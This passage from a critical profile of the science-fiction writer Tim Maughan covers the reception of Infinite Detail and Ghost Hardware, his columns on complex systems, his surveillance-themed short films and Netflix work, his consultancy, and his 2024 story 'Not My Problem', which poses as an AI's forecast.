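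Raven, who discloses that he is a friend of Maughan's, conceded that some passages read like lectures on how fragile modern society is. He excused them because the facts are right, which he said makes this "the hardest of hard science fiction". But accuracy doesn't make the passages less like lectures, and Maughan admitted to Newitz that he had not enjoyed stopping to explain things like ransomware. The passage about Janet's bandages works better because it explains where socks come from in one sentence. Splice Today also complained that the characters all sound alike and that the story never builds. A round-up in Strange Horizons compared the novel with Sarah Pinsker's *A Song for a New Day* and judged Maughan better at systems and Pinsker better at psychology.

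Moro praised the music, which he took as Maughan's model for how people might live and think after the internet. Valentina Palladino of Ars Technica, whom the publisher quotes, called the book one of the rare novels that people who enjoy it will want to reread. Locus' *The Guardian Best Science Fiction and Fantasy* (2019) reports that Adam Roberts named it his book of the year in his Guardian selection of the best science fiction and fantasy of 2019. It was one of ten finalists for the 2020 Locus Award for best first novel, which went to Tamsyn Muir's *Gideon the Ninth* (Locus, 2020). SFADB's *Locus Awards 2020* puts Maughan's novel tenth in its numbered list. The Neukom Awards shortlisted it in their debut category.

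*Infinite Detail* was ineligible for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, the main British prize for a science-fiction novel, because it had no UK edition. Allan found it odd that such a British book had needed an American publisher.

### *Ghost Hardware*

MCD followed the novel on 5 May 2020 with *Ghost Hardware*, a digital collection of three stories from the same world. One of them, "Limited Edition", was almost eight years old by then. In the title story, Anika uses virtual reality to uncover the layers of street art on Bristol's walls, looking for the work of an elusive artist. "Gulls" is about Mary before she came to the shop. She lives on a landfill site called the Tip, where people known as Gulls dig for anything of value. She finds a strange pair of glowing glasses in a dead man's jacket, and they might get her out.

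*Ghost Hardware* (FSG Originals, 2020) places the story "Gulls" before the crash. That cannot be right if Mary is 14 in the novel, ten years after the crash, because she would have been about four. The story makes more sense if it describes her life between the crash and the novel's first chapter, in which she sits drawing in paint-spattered glasses and remembers digging in filth with broken fingernails.

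## Columns, screen work, consultancy and writing about AI after the novel

The trader in *Infinite Detail* who says that nobody understands the markets is close to Maughan's own view. Late in 2020 he made a similar claim in "No One's Driving", his column for OneZero, which included an article titled "The Modern World Has Finally Become Too Complex for Any of Us to Understand". He argued that daily life now depends on vast systems that nobody can fully follow and so nobody really controls. His examples included automated supply chains and high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Between two and six billion shares change hands on the New York Stock Exchange on an average day.

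The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes a passage Maughan wrote while Donald Trump was refusing to concede the 2020 presidential election. Maughan wrote that most Americans do not understand their voting system, and that Trump was relying partly on this to spread stories about machines switching or deleting votes. He added that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Nigel Farage, then leader of Britain's Brexit Party, both had backgrounds in finance. He thought such people had seen how complicated the world had become and wanted to fill the gap in public understanding "with chaos and conspiracies rather than explanations".

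Two careers are weak evidence for a link between finance and conspiracy theories. Voting is also an odd example of a system too complex for anyone to understand, since election officials can explain how they count the votes and can recount them. The public's ignorance caused the damage there, and a good explanation might have repaired some of it. But there may be nobody who could fully explain high-frequency trading.

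In December 2020, Maughan discussed complex systems with Paris Marx, host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. According to the notes for the episode, *The Complex Systems that Govern Our Lives w/ Tim Maughan*, he argued that complex technological systems rob people of the power to decide their future together, and that predicting trends isn't hard for anyone who understands capitalism.

These claims mostly fit together, even though a world that nobody understands ought to be hard to predict, because a person can know what a company wants without knowing how its systems work. TCL opened factories abroad when Chinese wages rose, and an observer could have guessed that it would without knowing how a port's software finds a container. The profit motive is much less help in predicting when a system will break down and what else will stop working when it does.

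The title "No One's Driving" is harder to reconcile with his view of capitalism. If companies' motives explain so much, then people inside those companies are making decisions, as someone at TCL did in choosing Poland, and the public can hold them responsible. Maughan may also overestimate how easy prediction is. In 2013 he thought QR codes were becoming obsolete. He understood why advertisers wanted people to look at their posters, but he could not infer from that which technology they would be using ten years later.

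For several years Maughan kept a Twitter thread in which he reposted excited technology headlines and added the question "what could possibly go wrong?" He told HOLO that he asks this about every new technology. The method follows the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl's saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam rather than the car. At a Polish festival in 2020, Maughan had thirty people try it by writing headlines from the future, based on articles he had collected. The exercise produces possible outcomes, from the banal to the horrific, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. He also values the question as "an act of defiance" towards people who think entrepreneurs like Elon Musk deserve respectful silence.

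### Short films and a Netflix series

Maughan's film scripts from these years are often about people who cannot refuse such systems. He wrote *A Model Employee* (2019) for a series of short films about how large organisations use personal data. The series' creator, the researcher sava saheli singh, describes the films in *Screening Surveillance* as a public education resource. Canada's privacy commissioner helped fund them. Leila Khalilzadeh directed Maughan's script, which follows an aspiring DJ with a day job in a restaurant. According to Réalisatrices Équitables' *A Model Employee*, she has to wear a tracking wristband to keep the job, and it also tracks her life outside work. She tries to fool it, but then the device gets an upgrade. The wristband monitors more of her life than the face scans Maughan saw at Yuwei, where workers were scanned on their way to dinner. Berlinale Talents' *A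 Model Employee* lists screenings at a labour film festival in Toronto and at MUTEK Montréal, a festival of electronic music and digital art.

He wrote a second film for the series, *#tresdancing*, which premiered on 22 February 2022. Hingman Leung directed it, and Maughan shares the story credit with singh and has a small part as a neighbour. Frankie, a school student with a failing grade, can make up for it only by testing experimental augmented-reality glasses. They record and assess everything she sees and does, and she starts making decisions she would not otherwise have made. In the end she has to choose between her friends and her marks. The University of Ottawa's *A Short Film on AI, Surveillance and Educational Technologies* connects the plot with the pandemic, when schools and universities moved classes online and bought invasive software to watch students during exams. The glasses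 resemble the spex in "Paintwork", except that Frankie, unlike 3Cube and his neighbours, would fail a course if she took them off.

*The Intersection* (2021), a 15-minute film, is more hopeful. Superflux, a London design studio led by Anab Jain and Jon Ardern, made it for the Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay set up to fund social causes. According to Superflux's *the Intersection* (2021), the studio interviewed Maughan for its research, and he wrote the screenplay and dialogue. The research included a 108-page report and interviews with people in the United States, India, China and Britain.

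In the film, four people in the near future look back on a time when inequality and misinformation tore their society apart. Superflux took the form from *The Dust Bowl*, Ken Burns's documentary about the American droughts of the 1930s. Ericka is a veteran activist whose movement lost its way in an endless feed of conspiracy theories. Jake, a journalist, let AI systems steer his work towards clicks, which meant playing on his readers' "intensely monitored, precisely categorized fears". Amp, a hardware engineer, wanted to change the world but ended up finding new ways for technology companies to make money. Tammi's family refused to leave home before a storm because they thought the warnings were fake news, and she became a refugee in her own country. Their accounts overlap, and the last part shows the four together in the life they have since built.

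Superflux built the props for that life by hand, from materials people might have once mass production had shrunk. They include a wooden-style pack frame for carrying a server and sensors that warn a community of local dangers. The sensors connect directly to one another, much like the glasses on the Croft's network in *Infinite Detail*. *Superflux and Tim Maughan's new short futures film, The Intersection* (2021), a notice from the time of its release, called the story "hopepunk or solarpunk", two names for science fiction about people who cooperate to build a better and greener society. The fifteen-minute film has little time to explain how people whom the internet had so thoroughly misled came to trust one another again. Superflux published a viewing guide with it so that groups could discuss questions like that.

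Maughan probably reached his largest audience through *The Future Of*, a documentary series he worked on as a story producer and writer and also appeared in. Netflix released the twelve episodes in two halves, on 21 and 28 June 2022, according to Vital Thrills' *The Future Of Series Revealed by Netflix* (2022). Each episode runs for about twenty minutes and is about how technology might change one part of ordinary life. Netflix's *The Future Of* (2022) lists subjects including dogs, dating, houseplants, cheeseburgers and life after death. In the first episode, AI translates what dogs are trying to communicate.

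The publicity was much more optimistic than Maughan usually is. Netflix told Variety that people should expect more from the future "than the dystopia promised in current science fiction". Maughan had told HOLO that he wanted to push back against Silicon Valley optimism, which in his view borrows science fiction's imagery to sell products and leaves out its criticism. The series does include some criticism. The gaming episode covers the downsides of immersive technology, and the fashion episode deals with disposable clothes.

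### The consultancy

Maughan also sells his pessimistic outlook directly to clients as a consultant. On his website, he lists climate change, AI and augmented and virtual reality among the consultancy's subjects, and the World Health Organization, IKEA, Volkswagen, Arup and the research agency Canvas8 as clients. A design-fiction story can show such clients problems that a list of trends might miss, because it follows a character who has to live with a product or policy, as "Zero Hours" does with bidding for shifts.

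Maughan told HOLO that companies normally pay consultants to tell them "everything is going to be great", and that his service is "radically different". He found it hard to sell at first, but got more business after Trump became president. IKEA and Volkswagen both depend on the kind of supply chain he has criticised, so they had reason to listen to someone who had followed one to its source. His website doesn't describe what any client did with his work.

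### "Not My Problem"

*Not My Problem* is Maughan's most sustained treatment of AI. Noema, a Los Angeles magazine of ideas, published it on 31 October 2024 with the line "I asked an AI to predict the near future of art and creative work." In the introduction, a writer called Tim Maughan says that a Vancouver startup named Lathe emailed him in early 2023. It was building a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that writes in reply to a prompt. He almost deleted the email as spam, but Lathe was offering money.

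Maughan agreed to help on condition that he could first talk to the model about itself. Lathe wanted to sell it to writers as a tool, and Maughan wanted to know whether it could criticise its own effects. He asked "Lathie", as he calls it, to imitate his style and describe what AI would do to art over the next ten years. The rest of the piece is supposedly its answer, with a little editing and direction from him.

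The timeline starts in 2025, when galleries ban cameras because artists fear visitors will feed photographs of their work into image generators. A Korean watercolourist finds imitations of her paintings on T-shirts three days after her show opens in New York. An Indian illustrator learns from strangers' congratulations that someone has turned one of his pictures into a two-minute Coca-Cola advertisement. The bans protect artists but ruin many small galleries, which relied on visitors' photographs for publicity.

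By 2027 some artists are promoting "Organic Art", made by people and shown only in person. Tickets are expensive and the work is mostly bland. Its owners are not allowed to share pictures of it, so influencers film themselves reading out breathless descriptions. Maughan had written about art as an asset before, and Organic Art fits the introductory line to his February 2022 Noema piece, which calls art "toy money for the rich to play with".

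Most people in the story get Bixby Snyder, the leering star of a television comedy in *RoboCop* (1987), a film Maughan had mentioned on Tech Won't Save Us. The comedy appears in the film for less than a minute, as a joke about how bad television might become. In the story's 2026, somebody uses AI to make a full 23-minute episode as a parody of AI entertainment, but millions of viewers miss the parody and love it. Amazon, which owns the rights, has the clip taken down, then announces an official series. The series launches in 2028 as a service that lets viewers generate their own episodes, and the ones Amazon's software recommends tend to mock climate activists. Amazon replies that the show represents its fans' values.

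In a summer of disasters in 2031, heatwaves kill about half a million people and four million are forced from their homes. A bridge collapse at Ningbo closes a major Chinese export route for three months, and prices soar worldwide. Disney hands out free virtual-reality headsets in the refugee camps. By 2034 teenagers from the camps are leading protests at data centres and technology companies. At Google's headquarters, a mob in Bixby Snyder masks attacks their camp, chanting "You're not my problem", and dozens of protesters die or disappear. A young woman films herself in the smoke, accusing everyone who used AI for a quick profit instead of standing by other people. Millions watch the clip but argue only about whether it is real. The story ends with someone or something called Bixby Snyder announcing a run for president in 2036.

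Readers then learn from a note that the story is "a work of solely human-crafted speculative fiction", written without any AI. Those who believed the introduction have just read several thousand words thinking a machine wrote them. They may have blamed the software for the flatter passages, or been impressed that a program could be so hard on the companies that make such programs. Now they have to credit Maughan with both. This is uncomfortably close to the scene with the young woman's video, because readers who searched the story for signs of AI were doing what her viewers do, and may have paid as little attention to what she said.

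The trick has a weakness, because readers cannot check the note and must trust a writer who has just deceived them. "Human-crafted" also sounds much like the sales talk of the Organic Art movement, which Maughan mocks for several pages of the story. That may be deliberate. Either way, his position is awkward, because he relies on a label after showing how easily one changes the way people read.

The note makes the introduction fiction too, including the parts that sound autobiographical. Its narrator says he gave up pitching articles in 2023, after most of his good editors had gone and their publications had closed. He says his design-fiction work has almost dried up, and that he has heard of clients feeding ChatGPT the prompts they used to send him, along with samples of his earlier stories. Any of this may be true of Maughan, but the story isn't evidence of it. Maughan's consultancy was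 growing when he spoke to HOLO, though that interview probably dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The story's best argument about AI is in the 2027 entry. Freelance rates have collapsed and clients have disappeared, even though AI's work is still generic, because the hype alone has made human work seem less valuable. The argument holds even if AI improves, since that would give clients another reason to stop paying freelancers. The jokes about bland machine-made entertainment are more likely to become dated, because they assume that AI will keep producing the kind of material it was known for in 2024.

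### AI music and the record so far

One of the story's forecasts can already be checked. In the story, journalists discover in 2028 that Spotify is flooding its own platform with AI music to avoid paying artists, and that it owns 75 per cent of the most popular AI-generated music there. Most of it is background music, such as soft piano and meditation tracks. Human musicians cannot compete because Spotify's bots can detect what listeners want before anyone else does.

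The flood of AI music arrived early, at least at Spotify's French rival Deezer. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Maughan expected a platform to use AI music to save on royalties, but the more obvious business on Deezer has been to collect royalties through fake listeners.

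This does not settle how the forecast will turn out, and 2028 is still more than a year away. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, while the Spotify of the story does everything it can to promote its own. Deezer's figures show that people rarely look for AI music, but not what they would put up with if a platform played it to them by default.

### Since 2024

"Not My Problem" is Maughan's latest known work. His SF Encyclopedia entry, updated two weeks before the piece appeared, lists no novel after *Infinite Detail*. His website was still online in September 2026, with a 2023 copyright line. He may still be working despite the gap, because companies often keep the fiction they commission private and scripts can take years to reach the screen.
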